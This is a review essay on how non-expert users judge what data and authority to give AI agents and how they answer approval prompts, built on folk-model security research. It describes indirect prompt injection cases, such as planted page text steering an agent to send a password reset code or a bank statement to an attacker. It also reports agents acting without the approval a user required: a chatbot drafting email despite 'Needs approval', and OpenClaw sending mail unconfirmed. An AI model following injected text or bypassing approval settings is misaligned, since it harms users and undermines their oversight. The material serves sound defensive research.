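# How ordinary users judge what is safe to hand an AI agent, and how they answer its approval prompts

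## What users hand an agent and what its prompts ask of them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, browse the web, send messages, spend money or run commands for a user. Many agents stop before some of these actions and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny the action. Security researchers call this human-in-the-loop oversight, and the companies that make agents list it among their safeguards. How much safety it adds depends on the people who answer the prompts, many of whom have no background in computer security.

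When someone asks an agent to clear a week's worth of email and book travel to a family wedding, the agent needs information, content to read and authority to act. The information might include an airline password, a card number and a passport number. The content includes the emails and their attachments, hotel and airline pages, and perhaps an add-on, which is third-party material that extends an agent. An add-on might be a "skill" made up of instructions and scripts, or an MCP server, which connects the agent to outside tools. The authority is permission to send replies, delete newsletters and pay for a ticket.

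A user can hand over all of this with a single click. Connecting an email account gives the agent years of private correspondence, a steady supply of text from strangers and, often, the power to send mail in the user's name. Users hand over some information with hardly any sense of making a decision. Claude in Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic, takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, whatever is visible in those tabs becomes part of the conversation. Users can also give an agent access to an account without revealing the password. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that in the cloud browser of ChatGPT Work, an agent product from OpenAI, users type their passwords into a secure form and the model never sees them, but the agent still ends up inside a signed-in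 account.

Security practitioners make a similar division when they speak of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, because untrusted content provides a way in and external communication a way out. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, discusses one proposed fix, which is never to give one agent all three. An email agent, for example, might read mail only from known senders, or write only to approved addresses. The Forum concedes that this makes agents less useful. In the case of the wedding trip, an agent that can't open an unfamiliar hotel's page, or can't pass a passport number to an airline, can't book the trip. Authority is also broader than the trifecta's third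 item, because an agent with permission to delete or to pay can do damage without any data leaving.

### Why reading is risky

An ordinary mail program only displays an email, but an agent puts the text into its model's input, in the same stream of natural language as the user's request and the developer's instructions. The model chooses its next action based on the whole stream, and nothing in the format reliably separates the user's instructions from a stranger's sentence phrased like one. Developers train models to rank instructions by source and run classifiers on incoming text, which makes confusion less likely but still possible.

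Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. Someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives an example similar to the wedding trip. A user wants a restaurant for a group dinner and lets the agent check a calendar and recent emails. The user doesn't click a strange link or download anything, but while looking at restaurants, the agent comes across a planted comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a malicious site.

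Add-ons carry a stronger form of the same risk because a tool's output goes straight into the model's input. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can therefore run malicious code and inject instructions at the same time.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases that suggest this kind of text. They checked the matches through a mix of automatic grouping and manual inspection, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million. Finds from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 ("15.3K" in the abstract), but they can't be used to estimate frequency.

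Site operators had put four fifths of the Common Crawl instances of these texts on their own sites. Across the full collection, the largest group (8,894) was meant to disrupt the system reading the page. Nearly all of these were intended to make it produce garbage, and 157 contained commands, including some that erase data. Thousands more were objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or traps to identify bots, and 1,521 were meant to improve how an AI system would describe a product, a page or a job candidate. Most of the texts had little to do with theft, and only 13 were meant to obtain secrets.

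About 87% of the instances were invisible to a human visitor because the text was in page headers or code comments, or was the same color as the background. So someone who checks a page before letting an agent read it will usually find nothing wrong.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow instructions injected into a page. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models were given a page to summarize in one of four formats. Small models did worst, following the injected instruction in 8% of trials when the page was plain text. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of their trials. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The models had no tools, so the trials don't show how often a working agent would send or delete something because of an injected instruction.

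These numbers are fairly reassuring for casual browsing but less so for the wedding trip, because the archive holds no private inboxes, where an attacker can choose the recipient, and a search for known English phrases misses anything worded differently. Threat analysts at Google scanned Common Crawl with a similar method and also found mostly pranks, search manipulation and attempts to keep AI systems away, but the small malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Defences have also improved. Anthropic reports that known attack techniques succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests of Claude in Chrome, but it still tells users to stay on trusted sites for sensitive work.

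OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to give an agent access only to the data a task needs, check the details before confirming an action, and avoid broad orders, such as telling an agent to review all email and take whatever action is needed. A broad order like "Clear a week's worth of email" makes it easier for the agent to mistake injected text for part of the job.

### The prompt and its answers

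An approval prompt is usually a small card or dialog box. In ChatGPT, the card describes the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the answers the card may offer: deny, allow once, allow this and future low-risk actions on the same account, or always allow. Claude in Chrome's prompts work website by website, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists the choices as "Allow this time only", "Allow all for this website" and "Deny".

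Answering "once" permits only the current action, while "always" creates a standing rule that the agent applies to later actions nobody has seen yet. A person trying to book a hotel may not think of this as setting a security policy, but it is. Even so, "always" seldom covers everything. Claude in Chrome still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization, and Anthropic lists purchases among the actions it prohibits outright. OpenAI doesn't offer "always" for actions that need additional safety review.

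Some prompts cover a whole plan. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, the agent first proposes which websites it will visit and how it will do the task. Once the user approves, the agent can work within those limits, but it asks again before sensitive steps or visiting a site outside the plan. This reduces interruptions, but the user judges the plan before the agent has read any of the pages, and so before an injection could visibly affect what the agent does.

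Settings affect how often users see approval prompts. With ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting, it reads from a connected app without asking and seeks approval only before making changes. That is a sensible way to guard against unwanted changes. It works less well against prompt injection, because the injected text gets in through reading, and protection then depends on the user catching the action that follows.

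Claude in Chrome can ask before each action, skip approvals entirely, or leave most of the checking to an automated reviewer, a model that allows, blocks or escalates the agent's proposed actions. The automated reviewer is the default in the newer side panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, so a new user there may see few prompts without having chosen that setting.

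### What commercial agents ask

Somebody has to consult users about permissions, because the right permission depends on who is asking and why. A company could in principle spare users the prompts by fixing one policy for everybody, but that policy wouldn't suit them all. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would block a customer who wants to use a specialist travel service, and it would still let the agent send an airline the details of a customer who never wants them sent.

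To see how products do this, the two researchers tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up fresh accounts, looked for permission settings, and, where they could, granted limited access to a test Gmail account for the chatbots and a local folder for the desktop agents. They then gave the agents tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated the tasks under each available setting, and finally tried to revoke the permission. No ordinary users took part, so the results cover the products' permission requests but not how people respond to them.

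| Agent | When it asked the user | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action that came under a permission setting | No such option, though safety checks could refuse an action |
| Codex (OpenAI) | By default | Optional, off at the start, applies to all tools in a session |
| Claude chatbot | By default, but with exceptions | Sometimes approved actions without notice; no off switch |
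| Claude Cowork | Before tasks such as deleting files in a folder | None reported |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | None reported |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for that action, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2, 2026. An unrequested draft harms nobody, but a user who had picked that setting would reasonably, and wrongly, believe that Claude always asks first. In Claude Cowork, users who had given permission to delete files in a folder could not withdraw it within the app, and the permission was still active when the researchers reopened an old session.

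In ChatGPT's agent mode, the model controlled a remote browser and opened Gmail without asking permission, which it needed elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI says agent mode had confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" for certain sites, which is compatible with the finding if the company alone decided when those applied. OpenAI has since replaced agent mode with ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users of its cloud browser should expect requests for confirmation. Some accounts can now also choose "always allow" for connected apps, whereas the walkthrough found no way to approve anything in advance in chat mode. Anyone who had learned in June how ChatGPT asks for permission would have had to relearn it within months.

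The same paper surveys 21 research proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions, and academics' priorities differ from companies'. Twelve proposals try to reduce the user's effort, five of them by predicting the right policy from context without asking the user to specify anything. Only three have the user decide on each action as it comes up. Only six clearly let the user change or revoke a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents allow this within limits.

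*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 21 coding, computer-use and enterprise agents that companies and open-source projects had released by April 2026. All 21 rely on the user in some way. Sixteen have the user set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may touch, 15 ask for approval while the agent is running, and 14 take written rules. None uses a model to infer what the user wants and check each action against that, an approach many academics favour.

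Wang and colleagues treat this convergence as something like a natural experiment, evidence that human participation is more reliable than the automated alternatives. That seems too generous, since a company might ship approval prompts because they are cheap to build or because they leave responsibility with the customer. Anthropic, for example, tells users of Claude in Chrome that they remain responsible for everything it does in the browser on their behalf. Wang and colleagues also call current human participation "broken". Their better argument is that a model can lack information that only the user has. Only the traveller knows whether a passport number may go to a small travel agency, and a more capable model can't deduce that from a prompt that doesn't include it.

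The defaults are also changing. Besides the automatic mode in Claude in Chrome, there is a Codex option, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in which a second agent judges requests to go beyond the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex normally works, instead of the user. Someone still picks the mode, and in Claude in Chrome the agent may turn to the user when the reviewer has blocked an action.

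### Five steps

Wang and colleagues criticize security research for routinely assuming a "perfect user" who reads every warning, understands every dialog and never clicks "allow" out of fatigue. Suppose a hotel's email contained hidden text, and the agent booking the wedding trip now proposes to forward an old bank statement to an unfamiliar address. The approval prompt protects the user only if they manage the following.

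1. Hold a roughly right belief about the danger. Someone who thinks that emails only hurt people who click on links has no reason to worry about an agent reading them.
2. Notice the prompt, which may be the twentieth that afternoon.
3. Understand it. "Send an email" describes both a reply to the hotel and the theft of a bank statement, so the recipient and the attachment are what count.
4. Decide well, while wanting the trip booked and perhaps having little to check the request against.
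5. Leave sound rules behind, since an "always" given here will apply to messages the user never sees.

Failure at one step can undo success at the others. A careful reader with the wrong belief may study the card, recognize the bank statement and assume that the hotel needs it for the booking. A user with excellent judgment can't apply it if they chose "always allow" last week and no prompt appears. As a rough illustration, someone who got each of the five steps right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 59% of the time. The steps aren't really independent, and errors are likely to cluster, because people who think reading is harmless have less reason to look closely at what follows from it. Luck and product design can make up for some errors. A user may deny the request simply because the address looks odd, or a safety check may block it.

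Wrongly choosing "always" can also do more harm than wrongly choosing "once", because later actions stay approved even after the user has forgotten giving permission. A wrong "once" allows only one bad action, which the user may find in the sent folder the same evening.

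## How people without security training reason about threats

Home computer owners are in much the same position as users of AI agents. They have no security training, nobody else manages security for them, and they have to guess what an attacker might want. Rick Wash's *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010) is the best-known attempt to record those guesses. A folk model is an understanding of how something works that people without technical training share and act on, whether or not it is accurate.

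Wash interviewed 33 people in three cities in the American Midwest, in two rounds in 2007 and 2008. He excluded anyone with training in computers or security and chose a varied group, from a 19-year-old student to retirees over 70. In interviews of about 45 minutes, he asked broad questions about computer security and had people talk through hypothetical situations, such as finding a virus on their computer. In the second round, he looked for people who would contradict his conclusions from the first. A sample like this can show that some people think in a certain way, but not how many do.

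### Four kinds of virus and four kinds of hacker

The interviewees used "virus" for almost any malicious software. Some knew only that viruses were bad and couldn't say what one would do to them. Others thought a virus was a program so buggy that it crashes the computer, but that it does nothing until somebody installs and runs it. Still others thought people write viruses to annoy others, who catch them by opening the wrong email or visiting shady websites. The remaining view was that criminals use viruses to secretly collect personal and financial information.

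Interviewees' models of hackers also fell into four types. In the first, hackers are digital graffiti artists, technically gifted young people who break into anyone's computer to show off. In the second, they are burglars who take financial information from whichever computer is handy. In the third, they are professional criminals who target only "big fish", meaning rich or important people. In the fourth, they are contractors who have the graffiti artists' skills but work for criminals, and they mainly want large databases of customer records.

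Wash then compared the models with twelve common pieces of advice from Microsoft and two computer emergency response teams. The table summarizes the contrasts. Some entries state what a model implies rather than what anyone told Wash.

| Model | Advice that makes sense | Advice that seems pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses are simply bad | Being careful in general | Keeping up anti-virus software, since no particular harm comes to mind |
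| Viruses are buggy software | Care over what to download and install | Anti-virus software; care over which websites to look at |
| Viruses are mischief | Avoiding shady websites and unexpected attachments | Searching for infections on a computer that runs normally |
| Viruses support crime | Anti-virus software, updated often, with regular scans | Very little, since an infection may show no symptoms |
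| Hackers are graffiti artists | Security software that might keep intruders out | Guarding financial data in particular |
| Hackers are burglars | Keeping intruders out; regular scans, in case one left a virus behind | Very little, since any computer will do |
| Hackers want big fish | Precautions for the rich and well known | Nearly everything, for an ordinary person |
| Hackers are contractors | Precautions for companies with large databases | Nearly everything, on a home computer |

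Suppose a retired teacher believes that hackers go after executives and celebrities, and reads that she should use a different password for every account. Changing the passwords on her forty accounts would take a lot of work. If she is right about hackers, there is almost no chance that anyone will try her password, so changing it would bring almost no benefit. Ignoring the advice is reasonable given what she believes. Her belief is mistaken, though, because much of the attacking on the internet is automated, and a program can try stolen passwords on millions of accounts regardless of who owns them.

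A technical education doesn't reliably remove this belief. Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (*I Don't Know Too Much About It*, 2021) interviewed 20 computer science students at a British university, half of whom had taken a security course, and heard all four of Wash's hacker models. One student thought small security measures were enough for "average people". Another ran a server at home and could see automated programs constantly trying to break in, but trusted the password to keep them out.

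Attackers can exploit what the models leave out. Wash's example is the botnet, a network of hijacked home computers used to attack third parties. The owners may lose no money and notice nothing wrong, so people who watch for theft or a malfunctioning computer have nothing to react to. An unimportant person's computer is also as useful to a botnet as anyone else's. Wash's models also leave out attackers whom the victim knows. *Should I Worry?* (2018), a cross-cultural study of how people respond to account break-ins, adds four folk models of such attackers.

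### Where these beliefs come from

People rarely find out whether a security decision was a good one. Rader and Wash, in *Identifying Patterns in Informal Sources of Security Information*, call this a broken feedback loop. When a thief uses a stolen card number, the victim can hardly trace the theft back to the decision that gave the number away, and so learns nothing that would help next time. Without that feedback, people rely on what others tell them.

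*Stories as Informal Lessons About Security* (Rader, Wash and Brooks, 2012) collected 301 responses from students at a large Midwestern university, who were asked to write down a security story they had heard as if telling it to a friend. Most of the students had learned a lesson from such a story, and many had passed the story on, so one incident can shape the thinking of people several steps removed from it. Ten years later, *Replication* (Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues) repeated the survey with 299 people of more varied ages and education and confirmed many of the findings. Younger and better-educated people were less likely to change their thinking because of a story.

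Rader and Wash also compared the 301 stories with 1,072 newspaper articles from 2011 and 509 web pages of security advice from governments, universities and companies. They used a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and looked at the two most prominent topics in each text. Broadly, the stories from friends focused on who attacks, the expert advice on how attacks work, and the news articles on their consequences. Hackers were a prominent topic in 58% of the stories but only 2% of the advice pages. The advice pages dealt mostly with phishing and spam (55%) and with viruses, while the newspaper articles focused more on data breaches (37%) and national cybersecurity (36%).

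Someone who relies on friends may therefore hear a lot about hackers without learning how they get in. The advice pages could explain this, but they hardly mention the hackers people worry about, so readers may not see how the recommended precautions relate to that threat. The data are from 2011 and 2012, and what people now learn from videos, social media and chatbots could be quite different.

Experts could also tell stories about security. Fennell and Wash (2019), in *Do Stories Help People Adopt Two-factor Authentication*, found that stories made people more willing to turn on a second login step, although three studies did not establish why. But experts and laypeople seem to talk about security rarely. According to Gerber (2025), in *Social and Emotional Dimensions of Security and Privacy User Engagement*, non-experts seldom discuss it, and experts often hesitate to raise it with them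 for fear of boring or annoying them.

### What experts do differently

In *No One Can Hack My Mind* (2015), Ion, Reeder and Consolvo asked 231 security experts and 294 non-experts for the three most important things they did to stay safe online. Installing software updates was named by 35% of experts and 2% of non-experts, while anti-virus software was named by 7% of experts and 42% of non-experts. About a fifth of non-experts, but few experts, named visiting only websites they knew. Busse, Schäfer and Smith repeated the study in 2019 with 288 non-experts and 75 mostly European experts and found the gap just as wide.

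These answers are about priorities, so a non-expert who didn't name updates may still install them, or own a computer that installs them automatically. Still, the contrast fits the folk models. Anti-virus software makes sense to someone who pictures a bad program arriving from outside, and sticking to known websites makes sense to someone who pictures a bad neighborhood. An update repairs a weakness in a legitimate program before an attacker can use it, and none of the eight models obviously accounts for that.

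For *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?*, Herbert, Becker and colleagues (2022) surveyed a much broader public of 12,351 people in 12 countries, including China, India, Germany, Mexico and South Africa. They set quotas for age, gender and education, but in six of the countries they couldn't reach enough people with little schooling. Participants rated statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). The average scores on all eight topics were near the middle of the scale, which Herbert and colleagues interpret as a sign of uncertainty more than of firmly held misconceptions.

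People did best on malware, except that in every country they agreed that a PC can get infected if its owner clicks on a link. Herbert and colleagues count this as a misconception because a click alone is rarely enough to infect a computer with an up-to-date browser and operating system, and the danger comes from downloading and opening a file. They add that, at worst, the belief probably makes people overcautious.

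Judging a website by its appearance is more dangerous. Germany was the only country where people clearly rejected the statement that they could safely enter login details on any website that looks official, with an average of 1.87. Fraudsters copy real websites, so an official look doesn't show that a site is safe. Many people also took HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers have traditionally marked with a lock symbol, as a sign that a website is trustworthy. The average was 4.05 in India and above 3.5 everywhere else except Israel, Germany and the United States. HTTPS secures the connection to whoever runs the site, and a fraudster can set it up as easily as a bank can.

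The survey also measured attitudes, including one close to the big-fish model, "I am not rich or famous, so nobody is interested in accessing my data." People who scored one standard deviation higher on statements like this scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on misconceptions about malware, with country and other factors held constant. The association was far weaker for the belief that security is complicated (0.03). Victims of cybercrime held slightly fewer misconceptions about malware, and people who looked for security information held slightly more. A survey taken at a single time can't establish the causes of these associations. For example, confused people may look for information, or the information may confuse them.

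### Whether to correct a wrong model

Herbert and colleagues see debunking as a natural next step, and *Security Mental Model* (2018) states the general hope behind it, that there would be fewer security problems if people's mental models agreed with security policy. By contrast, Wash and Rader (2011) argue in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that home users needn't become more like experts, because even a "wrong" model sometimes produces good decisions. For example, somebody who overestimates the danger of clicking on a link will avoid many phishing sites. Wash and Rader would rather find out which beliefs lead to safe behavior and encourage those.

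Wash and Rader's later survey of a large representative sample of American internet users, *Too Much Knowledge?* (2015), gives this some support. Many participants held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to say they took protective measures. A lesson that replaces a crude but firm belief with a set of qualifications could leave people less safe. The 12-country survey offers similar evidence, since people with professional IT experience held slightly more misconceptions about malware than others did. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which treats excessive caution as an error.

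The argument's weakness is that a wrong model can be relied on only in circumstances where someone has checked its results. "Don't click on strange links" serves people well as long as they do the clicking themselves. When the threat changes, as it did with botnets, or when the technology does, the same belief can leave them exposed, and it gives them no way to tell that it has stopped working. It seems worth correcting the errors that affect the decision at hand, since correcting every error would be hopeless. For an agent, that would mean explaining that text can steer it and leaving out the details of encryption.

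In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that users are often rational to reject security advice because following it burdens them more than the attacks do. He doubts that ignorance is the main problem. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes more than a second a day to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

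Herley estimated that if every American internet user spent one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, the time would be worth about $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. That is more than 200 times his estimate of annual phishing losses, which was about $60 million.

Averages work well for losses that are small or that a bank refunds. They are less helpful when a few people lose their savings or years of private letters, and counting only a user's own costs leaves out the harm that a hijacked computer does to others. Still, unlike the folk models, Herley's argument explains why people who understand a threat well may ignore the advice about it.

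The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts. A user who spends five seconds on each of twenty prompts a day loses about ten hours a year. Prompts that eliminated a 1% yearly risk would justify that time only if the harm they prevented was as bad as losing more than 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. A stolen identity or an emptied account might be that bad, but a badly worded email wouldn't be.

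### Predictions for AI agents

None of Wash's interviewees had used an AI agent, so the predictions here are inferences from research on home computers and need testing. However, Blythe and Camp have already derived behavior from folk models in *Implementing Mental Models*. They programmed simulated computer users with models that earlier researchers had identified, and the simulated users behaved much like the people who hold those models.

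People who expect danger from programs and intruders may overlook it in text. None of the eight models covers text that does harm because a machine reads it, and an agent that obeys a planted instruction is neither a malicious program nor a computer that someone has broken into. If the models carry over to agents, people will rate an add-on that runs a program as riskier than an email or a document, even after an experimenter tells them that the agent could do equal damage in either case.

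The 12-country survey suggests that many people think the danger of email comes from clicking. If so, they would probably feel safer letting an agent read a suspicious message than opening its links themselves. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same message, telling one group that an agent will summarize it, and comparing how worried the groups are.

People who hold the big-fish model think they are too unimportant to attack, so they are likely to grant agents wider access than other people do and choose "always allow" more often. A malicious comment planted on a restaurant's page works on any agent that reads it, so being unimportant offers no protection against this attack. To test this prediction about access, researchers would have to measure the belief well before the task, and separately from how much people value their privacy, because someone who doesn't mind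 sharing would behave the same way.

When a hostile email leads an agent to propose something bizarre, such as forwarding an old bank statement to an unfamiliar address, a person who thinks in terms of buggy software may conclude that the agent has malfunctioned. The natural response is to deny the action and tell the agent to try again, with the email still in its input. Someone who thinks in terms of crime is probably more likely to stop the task and look for the cause.

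People who expect to notice an attack will probably take a month without trouble as evidence that their settings are safe, and loosen them. Herley's argument also predicts that people will loosen their settings, but because prompts take time. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could keep the number of prompts constant and vary only whether participants learn of a data leak they had failed to notice.

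Some beliefs about agents will have no precedent in beliefs about home computers. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, give the example of a user who believes that a coding agent can't read files listed in .gitignore. That list only specifies which files to leave out of version control, the recorded history of changes to the code. The agent may still read those files and send their contents to an outside company. Making this mistake takes some technical knowledge, so predictions from Wash's models will probably be more accurate for beginners than for programmers.

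Someone who thinks of hackers as burglars protects what a burglar would take. Such a user will probably hesitate to give an agent a card number or a password but connect an email account with much less thought, even though anyone who controls that account can use it to reset many of the user's other passwords.

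## Which information and access users withhold from an agent

Early users of AI agents guard passwords and financial details most closely, much as the burglar model predicts. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who had used agents that operate a browser or other software. Eleven had a postgraduate degree and only one was a woman, so they were not typical computer users. Even so, many had no clear idea what their agents collected or passed on. They worried most about screenshots, which can capture anything on the screen, and about passwords an agent might pick up during a login.

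Some users had devised their own protections. One cleared saved sessions and browsing history so that an agent would find little to read. Another replaced the names of people and organizations in work documents with codes and put the real names back afterward.

Zhang and colleagues used these interviews and an existing list of personal data types to build an add-on that hides personal data from an agent unless the user allows access. The add-on sorts the data into three levels.

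| Sensitivity | Types of data | What the add-on does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Financial information, ID, online identity, email | Pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny" |
| Medium | Name, address, phone number, demographic details, health information | Hides the data and lists them in a side panel |
| Low | Location, affiliation, time, educational record | Hides the data and lists them in a side panel |

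Another 14 people, with an average age of 23, then tried the add-on on tasks such as shopping and travel, and 13 preferred it to versions with fewer controls. The participants were extremely reluctant to let an agent see passwords, confidential work or core identity documents, but were fairly relaxed about their shopping history. Zhang and colleagues count university transcripts among the identity documents, although the add-on treats educational records as low in sensitivity. A ranking by data type will often misjudge how sensitive a piece of information is to its owner. The add-on also puts location in its lowest group, but somebody hiding from a violent former partner would put it first.

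The ranking also leaves out who receives the data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, describes contextual integrity, a theory that sharing accurate information can violate someone's privacy if it reaches the wrong recipient or serves the wrong purpose. For example, a patient could lose their job if a diagnosis meant for their doctor were emailed to their employer. Some researchers therefore ask people about specific pairs of data and recipients. One vignette reproduced in *PrivacySIM* (2026) pairs the content of emails with a local search app.

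### What chatbot users share

Far more people have used chatbots than agents. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) measured what chatbot users share. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Just over a third used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and 906 of these regular users completed the main survey and passed its quality checks. The questions covered the content users upload, the programs they connect, the sensitive data they enter, and their attempts to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give. About a quarter had made such an attempt.

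| Behavior | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared content they had not created | 39% | 35% |
| Gave the chatbot access to other programs | 24% | 16% |
| Did both | 12% | 8% |
| Entered sensitive information | 22% | 24% |
| Never removed sensitive details | 19% | 26% |

The connected programs were most often office software, calendars and email. At work, more than 92% said they had never entered a bank account number, a password or a passport number. The figures for sensitive information in general are probably too low, because on another question only 29% at work and 37% in leisure time said they didn't use a chatbot with sensitive information at all. People may also not realize they are sharing it. Grosse and Ebert give the example of someone who asks what to do about their depression, which may not feel like entering health data.

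Some 54% of respondents didn't know that a company could use their conversations to improve its models, and another 10% believed that theirs were not used. Only 14% knew that they could opt out, while 77% weren't sure. A user may therefore carefully leave out a passport number without knowing that the company could use the rest of the conversation for training.

Grosse and Ebert also looked for factors that predicted who would connect a chatbot to other programs. At work, the only significant predictor was whether the employer allowed chatbots. Concern about privacy and security didn't predict it, nor did confidence with technology.

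These are self-reports from 2024, when few people had an agent, and the share who connect other programs has probably grown since. According to *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), chatbot users tend to share health and lifestyle details but withhold whatever identifies them directly. They can do this when they type every word themselves, but an agent connected to their inbox will find their name on nearly every message.

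### Actions that can't be undone

Users must also decide what an agent may do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional work. In their written answers, many wanted the AI to do much of a task while they kept the final say.

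In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed what happens when an agent takes the final step by itself. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. None had used it or a comparable agent before. The researchers assigned the tasks, so the results show how students felt about delegating them but not which tasks they would have chosen to delegate.

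The students had OpenClaw find a tuition deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The study used invented documents and an email account set up for the test. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

Students most wanted the agent to ask before acting on the email task, where that wish averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. They also trusted the agent least with the email, at an average of 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for the others. Checking the assignment was meant to be the task with the highest stakes, but its ratings were similar to those for planning a schedule. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people are troubled more by an action that they can't reverse and that somebody else will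 see than by high stakes alone.

That is plausible, but these two tasks are a poor test of it. OpenClaw sent the email itself, but in the other task it only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ in several ways and that an experiment would have to vary reversibility and visibility separately.

The study uses the term "delegation regret" for a user's discomfort when an agent does acceptable work but takes an action the user wouldn't have authorized. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. OpenClaw had followed the instruction, but the student had a limit in mind that the instruction didn't mention. An approval prompt would have given the student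 a chance to apply that limit. Eight students were also surprised that OpenClaw had saved the schedule as a file without telling them.

The students' comments support the claim that they felt regret because the agent exceeded its authority, but errors may also have contributed. They rated the email task's success at 3.70, the lowest of the five tasks, so some may have been unhappy with the message itself. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing a preview. Students might have felt much less regret if they had seen a draft first.

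### Access granted at setup

People who install OpenClaw for their own use have to decide what it can access before they have seen it work. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from January 31 to April 26, 2026. They analyzed 73,093 first-person accounts, which they had used a language model to pick out and sort by what the writer cared about. About a tenth were mainly about what the agent could access and who controlled that access.

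Of the 2,425 posts in this group that described an outcome, 719 described exposure to risk, the most common outcome. The writers usually meant access they had granted and seldom harm they had suffered. One writer was afraid to connect the agent to company data. Another had installed the agent on a rented server to keep it away from personal files.

Ma and colleagues base this description on a close reading of 20 excerpts from the 719 posts, so it may not hold for all of them. The absence of harm is also hard to interpret, because users whose data leaked without their noticing would have nothing to report. Still, the users who wrote the posts seem to have understood that an agent can be dangerous before anything goes wrong.

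Users set most of this access during installation, when they chose which files, credentials and networks OpenClaw could reach. The default settings mattered a great deal. One user warned that they let anyone who found the computer's internet address control the agent, and listed four changes needed to secure it.

Later changes often gave the agent more access. Users described these changes in posts about what it could do on its own, and one planned to get it a phone number and a debit card. The posts can't show how common this is, since one person may have written many of them and enthusiasts are more likely to post. People who can install OpenClaw themselves also tend to be more technically skilled than people who click "Connect" in ChatGPT.

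### Trust based on results

Users may give an agent more access because it has been useful. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026), Shome, Krishnan and Das watched 31 people try two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most of the participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. On video calls, participants described their thoughts while having the agents plan a holiday, make slides or work out how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

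Participants learned what the agents could do mainly by using them. One thought they would have to supply source material for the slides, then found that the agent had done the research too. Another came to think of the agent as something like an administrative assistant. Others drew the wrong conclusion. When Operator prompted one user to "take over" and sign in to Google Slides, the user thought they were being told to make the slides by hand and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

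Some participants were wary of handing over credentials, and one didn't want to give an agent any Google account information. But users learn much less from an agent's results about how it protects their privacy than about how competent it is. They can't tell from a good set of slides which files the agent read or where it sent them, which is another case of Rader and Wash's broken feedback loop.

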